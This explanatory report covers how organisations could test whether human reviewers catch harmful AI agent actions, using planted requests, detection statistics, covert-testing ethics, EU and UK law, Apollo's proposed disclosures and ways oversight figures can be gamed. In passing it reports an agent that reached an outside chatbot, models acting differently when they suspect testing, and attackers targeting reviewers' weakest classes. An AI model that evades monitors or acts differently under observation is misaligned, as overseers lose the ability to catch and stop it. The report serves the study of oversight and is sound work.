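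Gan and Gan propose a fuller protocol for measuring what people can do without such a checker. The organisation specifies the class of error, the deadline for detecting it and the evidence reviewers would still have if the checker failed. It then plants errors in cases known to be correct and tests people on new cases with and without the checker, counting false alarms as well as misses. Finally, it scores the checker alone on the same cases.

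The results can be combined because, in the model, the squared d' values of independent sources of evidence add up. In the example, people without the checker detect 50% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is a d' of 1.645. With the checker, they detect 91.1% at the same false-alarm rate, a d' of 2.993. The squares are 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker contributes the difference, 6.25. On its own, it should have a d' of 2.5, the square root of 6.25.

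If real people scored only 2.5 with the checker, they would be doing no better than the checker alone, and would detect about 80% of errors instead of 91%. They might be deferring to it or noticing the same things. If the checker gives only a pass or fail, that explains some of the shortfall. Repeating the checker's own test on recent work can also show whether it has stopped detecting problems while still producing verdicts.

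To measure how reviewers respond when the checker wrongly passes a request, the company could show the same bad requests with a "passed" label to a random half of reviewers and without one to the rest. Comparing results with and without the checker doesn't isolate this effect. If the label lowers detection from 60% to 35%, about 62 tests of each kind would reliably detect the drop. Some real requests must also appear without labels, or reviewers could tell that unlabeled requests are tests. The checker can still run in the background on those requests, so nobody loses its protection.

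Gan and Gan also want organisations to repeat the tests over months to see whether skills fade. In their illustration, the square of d' falls by 0.37 per period. Detecting such a loss between two rounds of tests would take roughly 70 people, because the standard error with 100 bad and 100 clean cases is about 0.8. They describe the protocol as a set of proposed questions, not a validated standard, and their figures come from a model.

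Their tests are more like an exam than everyday work, so comparing results from the two can help show why reviewers miss bad actions. If reviewers catch 80% of bad actions in a test session but 40% of similar ones in the queue, they can recognise the danger but usually aren't looking. If they catch 40% in both, reminding them to pay attention probably won't help.

### Dangers that nobody planted

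People do worse with unfamiliar examples, even within the classes of bad action that a company tests. The screeners in the study by Sterchi and colleagues detected 79% of the prohibited items they knew from training but 58% of new ones, with the same false-alarm rate. The new items were still things like guns and knives, so an entirely new type of danger could be much harder to notice.

The company can measure part of this effect by keeping some items in reserve, as Apollo did when it tested Anthropic's classifier, and comparing results on those items with results on familiar ones. It can also ask a separate team to write requests meant to fool reviewers, including a misleading description from the agent.

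If an agent or attacker is deliberately hiding harm, the average detection rate is the wrong figure to rely on. Suppose reviewers catch 90%, 80%, 60% and 10% of the four classes of bad action. The average is 60%, but an attacker who knows the weak spot will choose the fourth class and succeed nine times out of ten. Gan and Gan add that an attacker can go outside the tested classes or make many attempts. Even at a 60% detection rate, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

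### When tests make bad actions less rare

If one real request in 1,000 is bad, planting another 2% makes bad requests about 20 times as common. People miss rare targets more often than common ones (the low-prevalence effect), so the tests may make reviewers look more careful than they would be without them.

A browser game gives an idea of how people perform when they expect danger. Players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Some commands are routine, such as `npm test`, and others are threats, such as an attempt to read the player's cloud passwords. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players made 409,000 decisions and missed about a third of the threats. Anthropic's testers missed 86%. People playing a game about spotting threats are surely looking for them, but the commands and the people also differed, so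 expectation may explain only part of the gap.

The company could measure how the frequency of planted tests affects detection by planting them at two rates, say 0.5% and 2% of requests. It would need about 356 tests at each rate to reliably distinguish 60% detection from 70%. At the 0.5% rate, ten reviewers would take 119 working days to get through that many tests. If detection falls as tests become rarer, it is probably even lower in a queue with no tests.

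This bias matters most if the company tests for a month and then stops. If it tests permanently, the extra alertness becomes part of the safeguard, and it should carry over to real requests as long as reviewers can't tell those from tests.

### What the interruptions cost

Suppose each test takes a minute, including the message that reveals it, and the company plants as many controls as bad items. Each reviewer then loses about two and a half minutes a day, and 100 tests with their controls take the team 3 hours and 20 minutes. A developer working on a difficult problem loses more than the minute, because refocusing takes time. Writing the items, building the decoys and having judges confirm everything probably costs the company more than the reviewers' time.

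More requests might also make reviewers less careful. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one. For a reviewer past that limit, two or three planted requests a day would lower detection by about five points. Turan assumed this rate and did not measure it, so the real effect could be larger or negligible. The company can avoid adding to each reviewer's load by letting two or three harmless commands a day, such as test runs that everyone approves anyway, run without approval.

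## When is it fair to test reviewers without telling them which items are tests?

A planted test takes up reviewers' time and also deceives them by presenting an invented request as a real one. How much they can fairly object depends largely on what they knew beforehand.

Airport screeners and most staff who receive simulated phishing emails know that tests occur, but not which items are tests. An employer could instead hide the fact that it tests staff at all, or a tester could send planted items to outsiders who never agreed to take part. An argument that justifies testing the screeners may not justify the other two arrangements.

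### How much secrecy does a test need?

The main argument for hiding the tests is accuracy, because a test that reviewers recognise would mostly measure their best behaviour, as open observation did in the hand hygiene studies. Another argument is that the people harmed by a miss are usually passengers, patients or customers, who have a strong interest in knowing how well the safeguard works.

This is a good argument for hiding which requests are tests, but a weaker one for hiding the programme itself. A reviewer who knows that 2% of requests are planted can only be sure of catching them by examining every request, which is what the employer wants. A secret programme would better show how people review when nobody tests them, but it would stop being secret the first time a reviewer was told that a request had been a test. An employer that wants such a baseline could announce that tests will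 start at some point in the next year, and then wait a few months.

Covert tests can also harm the people who take them. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that falling for a simulated email may embarrass employees and make them trust the company less. Their 2024 study had a waiver of informed consent because employees who expected it would probably have behaved differently. In their earlier 15-month experiment, the company neither asked for consent nor debriefed participants. Under an American college's rules, CSS IRB's *SOP #14 Deception in Research w/ Sample Debriefing Scripts*, researchers should debrief people as early as feasible, unless this might do more harm than the deception.

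Telling staff about a programme also doesn't give the employer permission for everything it adds later. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a university that told its staff about three rounds of simulated phishing, then trained a language model on their correspondence to write more convincing emails for a fourth. The same objection would apply to a company that searched a reviewer's past approvals for weak spots and wrote tests to exploit them.

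### Flawed patches for Linux

Many companies and volunteers develop the Linux operating system together, and its maintainers decide which proposed changes, or patches, to accept into its core, the kernel. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent maintainers patches under false names, without their consent, to see whether they would catch deliberate flaws.

Cook (2021) lists five patches in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, but the University of Minnesota (2021) counts four, one of them valid, in *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings*. Feitelson (2021) reports that three patches contained bugs and maintainers rejected all three, in *We do not appreciate being experimented on*.

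The university's ethics board did not review the experiment beforehand. According to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, the researchers hadn't realised that they were enrolling people in a study. They contacted the board only when advised to during peer review, and it ruled that the work wasn't research on human subjects. The researchers argued that they had only sought feedback from the Linux community. Feitelson replies that a community consists of individuals, and that the researchers recognised that approving faulty code could embarrass a maintainer.

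The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted the paper. In April 2021, members of the same university sent five more patches from a different project, which the university says were low-quality but submitted in good faith. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, thought they were another test, banned the university from contributing and began removing its earlier patches. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper, and security conferences set up committees to examine the ethics of submissions.

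In their apology, which Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List* reproduces, the researchers explained that asking permission would have put the maintainers on the lookout. They also said that the flawed code had only ever existed in emails, and the university's statement supports this by confirming that the patches never got past review. But the need to avoid alerting maintainers doesn't rule out every form of permission. Project leaders could have approved the test without warning the maintainers who would receive the patches, or maintainers could have volunteered months ahead.

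Feitelson surveyed 168 developers and 56 researchers about the case. Most thought the ban was justified, and only about 13% agreed that the experiment wasn't human research. Many developers would have accepted a test that project leaders had cleared in advance. But only 9% of the developers he invited responded, and they may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

The current rules are stricter. The Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines* require explicit agreement from each developer involved in an experiment. They treat developers as having agreed to receive patches sent in good faith, but not deliberately flawed ones. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024) relied on this distinction in sending maintainers real fixes for 32 problems and reporting their responses.

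The Minnesota experiment also produced very little information for the amount of work it caused. If maintainers caught three flawed patches out of three, their true detection rate could be anywhere from 29% to 100%. Kernel developers had to re-review 435 of the university's contributions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers who helped. Most of that work resulted from lost trust, because after one covert test, developers suspected that honest mistakes were further tests.

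Another reader in the same discussion compared the patches to the phishing tests at his workplace. Someone replied that a senior manager authorises such tests, and that employees have probably accepted them as a condition of using the company's systems. A company that tests its own reviewers has this authority, but can lose it if a planted item leaves the company. For example, if its agent sends a flawed change to a public project, the reviewer there is in the same position as the Linux maintainers.

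### A holiday bonus that didn't exist

In December 2020, employees of GoDaddy, which registers internet addresses, received a phishing test in the form of an email offering a $650 holiday bonus if they filled in their details within four days. The Copper Courier's *GoDaddy Employees Were Told They Were Getting a Holiday Bonus* (2020) reports that roughly 500 people failed and that the company told them to retake its security training. GoDaddy had laid off or reassigned hundreds of people that year.

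GoDaddy apologised for upsetting employees but said the test had mimicked real attacks, NDTV reports. The company had good reason to test its staff, since a breach had exposed the login details of 28,000 customers earlier that year. But an employer doesn't have to exploit people's money worries just because criminals do. The most successful email at UC San Diego Health was about a vacation policy, so a test can be difficult without promising anyone money.

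The email also apparently came from an address at GoDaddy's own domain, so checking the sender would have reassured a careful employee. Real attackers can fake or take over internal addresses too, but blocking such emails is partly the company's job. In *Lessons Learned from GoDaddy’s Email Phishing Simulation Debacle*, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that employers shouldn't expect ordinary employees to stop every threat.

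A planted approval request can upset reviewers needlessly too. For example, a request that appears to publish a colleague's medical records tests the same skill as one that appears to publish an invented customer's. An organisation described in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) has a committee of trusted staff approve test emails before they go out. A company could ask a few reviewers to do the same for planted requests, as long as it doesn't then test them on the requests they have seen.

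### What should follow from a miss?

The least controversial way to use a test result is to show it to the reviewer and explain the danger. Team results can also help identify confusing prompts without identifying anyone. Requiring training after a single miss is harder to justify. At the example ten-reviewer company, each person gets about 25 tests a month. Even someone who catches 90% of bad actions has a 93% chance of missing at least one of 25, so a rule like GoDaddy's would send nearly everyone for retraining every month.

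Decisions about pay or dismissal need a much more reliable score, ideally above 0.9 on the scale used for airport screeners. If reviewers' true detection rates are typically ten percentage points above or below an average of 60%, reaching 0.9 takes about 216 tests, or 180 working days at the company's rate. The score also has to account for false alarms, and reviewers need tests of equal difficulty and a chance to dispute whether an item was bad.

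Outside researchers who run the tests may face a conflict of interest. Feitelson asks whether researchers who rank a company's developers owe loyalty to the company that invited them or to the developers who trusted them and might lose their jobs. Researchers can avoid much of this conflict by agreeing before the first test that the company will receive only group results.

### Who is to blame when there are too many requests?

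Suppose a proper examination takes three minutes and a reviewer has to decide 400 requests in an eight-hour day. The reviewer can examine only 160 of them, or 40%. If they pick those at random, judge them perfectly and approve the rest, their detection rate will be 40%. A reviewer with a detection rate of 36% is therefore catching nine out of ten of the bad actions they have time to examine.

Blaming this reviewer for the other misses would be unfair unless they had a realistic alternative. They could refuse every request they didn't have time to examine, but only if the employer accepted the delays. It would be fairer to blame a reviewer who has enough time, the necessary information and the authority to refuse, or one who hides the problem from a manager willing to fix it.

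The company can measure how much the workload matters by giving reviewers 150 requests on some randomly chosen days and 400 on others. If they catch 80% of planted actions on the quiet days and 36% on the busy ones, the volume explains most of the misses. The results should then count against the company if it keeps the same quota, because it knows that reviewers will miss most bad actions and can't reasonably present their approvals as an effective safeguard.

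The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A planted test can provide evidence of whether that support is adequate.

### Notice, proportionality and consultation

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to records of how named reviewers respond to tests, because those records are personal data. Consent is rarely a valid legal basis, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. A company would more likely rely on a legitimate interest, such as protecting customers, and would have to show that the tests are necessary and don't unduly harm the reviewers. It must tell reviewers what data it collects and why, who receives the data and how long it keeps the data. These duties don't seem to require it to reveal which requests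 are tests.

The GDPR also requires an organisation to complete a written assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people, and systematic monitoring of staff may well pose such a risk. It restricts fully automated decisions with serious consequences, so an organisation generally can't let software dismiss a reviewer just because their score has fallen below a threshold.

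Human rights law also makes it hard to justify keeping a whole programme secret. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had dismissed an engineer after monitoring his messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because its courts hadn't established whether he had been told about the monitoring in advance. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted ten days of hidden filming in a supermarket whose manager reasonably suspected serious theft. An employer that secretly and permanently tested reviewers whom nobody suspected of misconduct would have a much weaker case.

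Duties to consult staff vary by country. In Germany, a works council elected by employees has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A tool that records each reviewer's test results would almost certainly qualify, so an employer with a works council would need the council's agreement before introducing it.

### Testing yourself

A developer who works alone could turn on a setting that plants harmless test commands at random. This avoids most of the ethical problems, because the developer has chosen to be deceived and nobody else needs to see the score. Someone else should write the test commands, though, or the developer would recognise them. Even 20 tests can reveal a serious problem, since a developer who approves 18 of them very probably detects fewer than a third of such commands.

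If the company that makes the agent wants to plant tests, clearly asking users for consent when they first start the agent would be fairer than planting tests by default and treating acceptance of its terms of service as consent. Feitelson describes an experiment in which researchers altered the emotional content that 689,003 Facebook users saw. The researchers considered acceptance of Facebook's data policy to be informed consent, but the journal's editor later published an expression of concern. The scores should also stay on the user's computer, because a private exercise becomes monitoring if an employer can demand the results.

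### Real attacks and false alarms

If 2% of the requests in a queue are planted tests and 0.1% of the rest are dangerous, a reviewer who assumes that a dangerous request is a test will be right about 95% of the time. Rejecting the request still stops the action, but if the request was real and the reviewer doesn't report it, an agent under an attacker's control can try something else.

A message that identifies each test right after the decision largely solves this problem, because reviewers must treat a dangerous request without such a message as real. The agent must not be able to produce the message, or an attacker could use a fake one to stop reviewers from raising the alarm.

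But the message can also fail to appear, as it did at Atlanta's airport in April 2006. A screener saw what looked like a bomb on her X-ray screen and pressed the button that should have told her it was a test, but the system didn't respond, according to AviationPros. *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (Schneier, 2006) describes how staff searched the bags by hand, found nothing and raised the alarm. They might still have missed a real bomb. Officials closed the checkpoints for about two hours, affecting at least 120 flights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A ‘Suspicious Image’ Disrupts Atlanta Airport*.

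The screener did what she should have done, but the airport had no quick, independent way to find out whether the image was a test. A company that plants requests needs someone on duty who can check the register of tests even when the approval software has failed. If its ten reviewers together catch 60% of 12 tests a day, and the message fails once in 1,000 tests, this person would resolve a false alarm about every 140 working days. The company should also suspend testing during a real security incident, when any confusion could do serious harm.

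### Terms that both sides could accept

Defenders and critics of covert testing may never agree on whether scores should affect anyone's pay. But defenders mainly need reviewers not to know which requests are tests, and critics could probably accept that under these conditions:

- Reviewers know that the programme exists, what it records and who sees the results, and they or their representatives have a say before it starts.
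- Planted items never reach people outside the organisation unless those people have agreed to take part.
- A group that includes reviewers approves the items, and rejects any that are needlessly cruel or impossible to catch with the time and information available.
- The software reveals each test immediately after the decision, and a person on duty can confirm whether a suspicious request is real.
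- The employer looks for problems with the prompts and the workload before it blames a reviewer.
- Nobody faces a penalty for a single miss, and anyone whose score could affect their job can see the evidence and challenge it.

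## What should organisations have to report, and how could the figures be gamed?

A law could require companies to test their reviewers and report the results. So far, EU and UK law mostly sets conditions for human oversight, such as training and authority, rather than requiring companies to measure how many bad actions reviewers catch.

### Effective oversight, but no detection rate

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must choose competent overseers and support them (European Commission, *Article 26*).

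Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate. Gan and Gan add that neither article specifies how to maintain overseers' competence when AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could cope if an automated component failed.

The duty on automation bias may not achieve much either. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires developers to enable awareness of the bias. A warning on the screen might be enough to comply, but people can know about the bias and still defer to the system. For remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces on camera, the Act generally requires two people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. An inspector can easily count two signatures, but these may not show that the checks were separate, since the nurses in Sydney almost always signed for a double-check without doing it independently.

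Lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Article 14* page gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing product safety laws. An ordinary coding agent is probably not high-risk, so the duties wouldn't apply to most approvals at a developer's terminal.

### When does a person's involvement count?

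The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. These restrictions could cover an agent that proposes to reject a job applicant, but not one that deletes old code branches. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, explains that EU guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review". If the reviewer rubber-stamps the system's proposals, the decisions still count as automated.

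*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), published by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists criteria for meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). The ICO says the reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the decision before it takes effect. Organisations should also record how the reviewer was involved. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The criteria don't include an agreement rate, a minimum review time or a test with known errors.

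The ICO came closer to using agreement rates in 2019. According to Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, the ICO wanted organisations' risk reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because a careful reviewer will also routinely agree with a system that is usually right.

The 2026 guidance is still a draft. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned to publish the final version in the summer and that a statutory code was not expected to take effect until 2027. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

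The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, suggests more concrete evidence in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It recommends regular external audits of how much operators depend on a system's output and whether they have enough time. It also presents threat image projection as a way to keep operators attentive, and describes a proposal that institutions share the results of human oversight tests. The EDPS says it isn't interpreting the law, so these are suggestions rather than duties.

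The EDPS gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS acknowledges that this may reflect trust in the system, but thinks it also raises doubts about whether the officers exercised their own judgment. As with the 97% approval rate for Claude Code, the figure alone doesn't show whether they did.

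The law also gives organisations a reason not to test their reviewers. Suppose a lender plants wrong recommendations to refuse credit and finds that its staff overrule only 10% of them. A rejected customer could use that result to argue that the lender's decisions are really automated. In the EU, the lender would then need a specific justification, such as the customer's explicit consent. Rijo explains that the UK has allowed most significant automated decisions since February 2026, provided there are safeguards. A British lender with weak human review could admit that its decisions are automated and provide the safeguards instead. A duty to test and report would stop organisations from protecting themselves by not testing.

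### Apollo's proposed disclosures

In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed that leading AI companies disclose how well people still oversee the agents that do much of the companies' research. They want a US government centre for AI standards to develop a common reporting standard. Three of their measures concern human scrutiny:

- the share of seeded flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that neither automated monitors nor people identify
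- the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy
- the share of seeded flawed proposals for major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, that people override.

As they note, no such figures are public yet for the companies' own human reviewers, and Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't extensively evaluated its human review step. The figures would probably overstate detection in real use, because AI models, like people, behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

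The first measure would give the public a useful figure for the whole safeguard, but it could hide how much the human reviewers contribute. Suppose two companies each plant 100 flaws. At one, the monitors catch 95 and the reviewers catch none of the other five. At the other, the monitors catch 80 and the reviewers catch 15 of the other 20. Both companies miss 5%, but only the second company's reviewers would be much help if the monitors failed. Companies should report the results for each stage as well as the total.

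The wording also leaves a loophole, because a flaw counts as identified if a monitor flags it, even if a person dismisses the flag. A monitor that flagged everything would have a miss rate of zero, even if nobody read the flags. This matters at Anthropic, where people examine only about 50 flagged transcripts a week. A stricter definition would count a flaw as caught only if someone or something stopped it or acted to limit the damage.

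An incident at OpenAI shows why organisations should report each delay in the second measure separately. An agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Reporting only the time until review would have shown a response within 18 minutes, although the agent could have kept going for almost three hours.

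The delays would also show when a human review team can't keep up. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people continued to review 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take about two years. They acknowledge that a company could probably speed up in an emergency.

### What reactor operators and laboratories have to prove

Some laws already require trained staff to take regular tests or keep in practice. Gan and Gan report that American nuclear reactor operators must take an operating test every year and, to keep their licence active, work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

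Minimum amounts of practice would be easy to verify for reviewers too, but a reviewer could meet a quota of 500 approvals by pressing Enter 500 times without reading the requests. An annual test is better evidence of ability, but it wouldn't show how closely reviewers read requests in their normal work, because they would know they were being tested.

The tests for American clinical laboratories are closer to everyday work. An outside programme supplies samples without revealing their contents. The law requires the laboratory to treat them like patients' samples and forbids sending them to another laboratory for analysis.

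A laboratory may still recognise a test sample and give it to its best technician or analyse it twice. Hospital staff cleaned their hands much more often when they knew they were being observed than when they were observed covertly, so a similar effect in laboratories would be unsurprising. Blind submission avoids this problem because the clinic sends the test sample under an invented patient's name, which gives the laboratory no reason to treat it differently.

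Using both methods would show how much difference the special care makes. If a laboratory got 2% of recognised samples wrong but 10% of disguised ones, its official result would understate its error rate by a factor of five. Disguised samples also test steps outside the analysis, such as labelling and reporting the result to the right doctor.

A regulator could adapt this approach to approval requests. Every organisation with high-risk agents could take an announced test, while an outside tester planted disguised requests at a few of them, chosen at random. The gap between the two results would show roughly how far to discount the announced scores. The regulator would need to be careful applying the average gap to any one organisation, since some have more to gain from preparing than others.

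### How figures can improve without better review

A measure becomes less reliable once someone has a reason to improve the number rather than the work it measures. The EDPS describes this happening in Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees processed them without proper review. A company that has to report only how many actions its people reviewed would have a similar incentive to put volume ahead of scrutiny.

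**Minimum viewing times** are easy to meet by waiting. A reviewer can open 20 requests in separate tabs, leave for five minutes and then approve them all. Every approval would pass a 30-second minimum. An auditor could expose this by adding up the viewing times, which would total 100 minutes in a five-minute period. But the auditor couldn't detect a reviewer who opens one request at a time and waits without reading it.

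Reviewers can meet **rejection quotas** by refusing harmless requests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are bad and the regulator expects a rejection rate of 5%. A reviewer can reach 5% by refusing 50 test runs, which the agent can easily propose again, and approving everything else. The detection rate is then zero, because the reviewer has approved all 10 bad requests.

Pressure can also reduce rejections. In Poland, a system sorted job seekers into groups that received different levels of support, and advisers could formally override it. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A regulator that treats every unusual rejection rate as suspicious may lead organisations to aim for the average.

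**Seeded items** can be made too easy. A team that catches 90% of obvious dangers and 30% of subtle ones scores 60% on an equal mix, but 84% if nine out of ten items are obvious. Rating the items for difficulty helps, as long as the team's own managers don't do the rating.

**Advance warning** can make a good test useless. Suppose reviewers catch 85% of bad actions in a week when they expect tests and 40% in the other 51 weeks. The company can truthfully report the 85% figure, although its average for the year is about 41%. During the test week, it could also put its best reviewers on duty or reduce the number of requests.

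A company can raise its score after the test by leaving out results. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted actions and the company excludes 15 of the 40 misses as "ambiguous", the score rises from 60% to 71%. If the true rate is 60%, running four rounds of 25 tests and reporting only the best one would typically give a score of about 70%. Missing results can make a score misleading even if nobody left them out deliberately. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office called on the Transportation Security Administration to ensure that its airport screening test data were complete.

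**Response times** improve when reviewers dismiss flags quickly. If they close 90 flags as false alarms within a minute and take five hours over the ten real problems, the median is under a minute. Leaving unresolved cases out of the figures also makes response times look shorter. Pistillo and colleagues recommend separately reporting the flags that AI agents resolve without a person, which would stop a company from using fast automated decisions to hide slow human ones.

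### Which combinations are harder to game?

Measures work better together when cheating on one makes another worse. Suppose a regulator expects a median viewing time of at least 30 seconds and a rejection rate of 3%. These three reviewers all comply:

| What the reviewer does | Median viewing time | Rejection rate | Seeded bad actions rejected | Acceptable look-alikes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
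| Examines each request | 35 seconds | 3% | 70% | 10% |
| Waits, then refuses a few test runs | 35 seconds | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Waits, then refuses anything with an alarming word | 35 seconds | 3% | 70% | 70% |

The first two figures can't distinguish the reviewers, but the detection rate exposes the second and the false-alarm rate on look-alikes exposes the third. To do well on both rates, a reviewer has to tell bad actions from acceptable ones, which is the skill the regulator cares about.

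This combination still fails if reviewers can recognise the planted items. Independent re-review of real approvals can check for this. If reviewers catch 90% of planted actions but re-review suggests they catch about half of the real ones, the tests are too easy or too recognisable. The workload matters too, because a good score on a day with 50 requests doesn't show how the team copes with 400.

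A useful report would include detection and false-alarm rates with the number of tests behind them, the results of re-review, and the number of requests per reviewer. The number of tests matters because a 90% detection rate from 10 tests is compatible with a true rate as low as 56%, while the same result from 100 tests is compatible only with true rates above about 82%. The report should also state what share of the agent's actions never reached a person, because a company could otherwise improve its reviewers' score by letting the difficult requests run automatically.

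Reporting all this would be excessive for a solo developer or for an agent that only tidies a test folder. Article 14 already ties oversight measures to a system's risk and autonomy, and reporting requirements could be tied to them too.

### Who should run the tests?

An organisation that writes, schedules and scores its own tests can use most of the tricks above. An outside tester should choose the test requests and the timing, and have the requests confirmed as bad before the test starts. Registering each test with the regulator in advance would make it hard to drop a round with poor results later. The organisation would still have to help insert the requests safely, so a few of its staff would know about the tests. Those staff should neither review requests nor manage the people who do.

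Being paid by the company can compromise an outside tester too, since the company may prefer a tester who gives good scores. The proposal for sharing test results that the EDPS describes also includes term limits or rotation for auditors, so that they don't become too close to the organisations they assess. The agent's maker isn't a neutral choice either. If it also sells an automated reviewer, it benefits when people do badly on the test. Apollo, which already tests AI companies' monitors, could gain work from its own proposal, though this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

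Independent assessors also need access to the evidence. Pistillo and colleagues want third parties or government assessors to examine companies' reports, and doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run. In what they call the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check of how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped partway through. A tester who saw only the approval requests a company selected would have the same problem.

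Regulators would also have to decide what happens after a bad result. A fixed pass mark, such as 80%, is simple to enforce but gives organisations a strong reason to argue for easier items. Requiring them to publish the figures and fix the causes of low scores creates less pressure to cheat, though some may publish a poor score every year and change nothing. A regulator could punish concealment or tampering immediately, and penalise low scores only if an organisation fails to improve or to limit what its agents can do.

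Publishing every detail would help attackers. If a company reveals that its reviewers catch 90% of destructive commands but only 10% of disguised ones, attackers will know to disguise their commands. The public could get the overall rates, the number of tests and the name of the tester, and the regulator could receive the results for each class of action in confidence.
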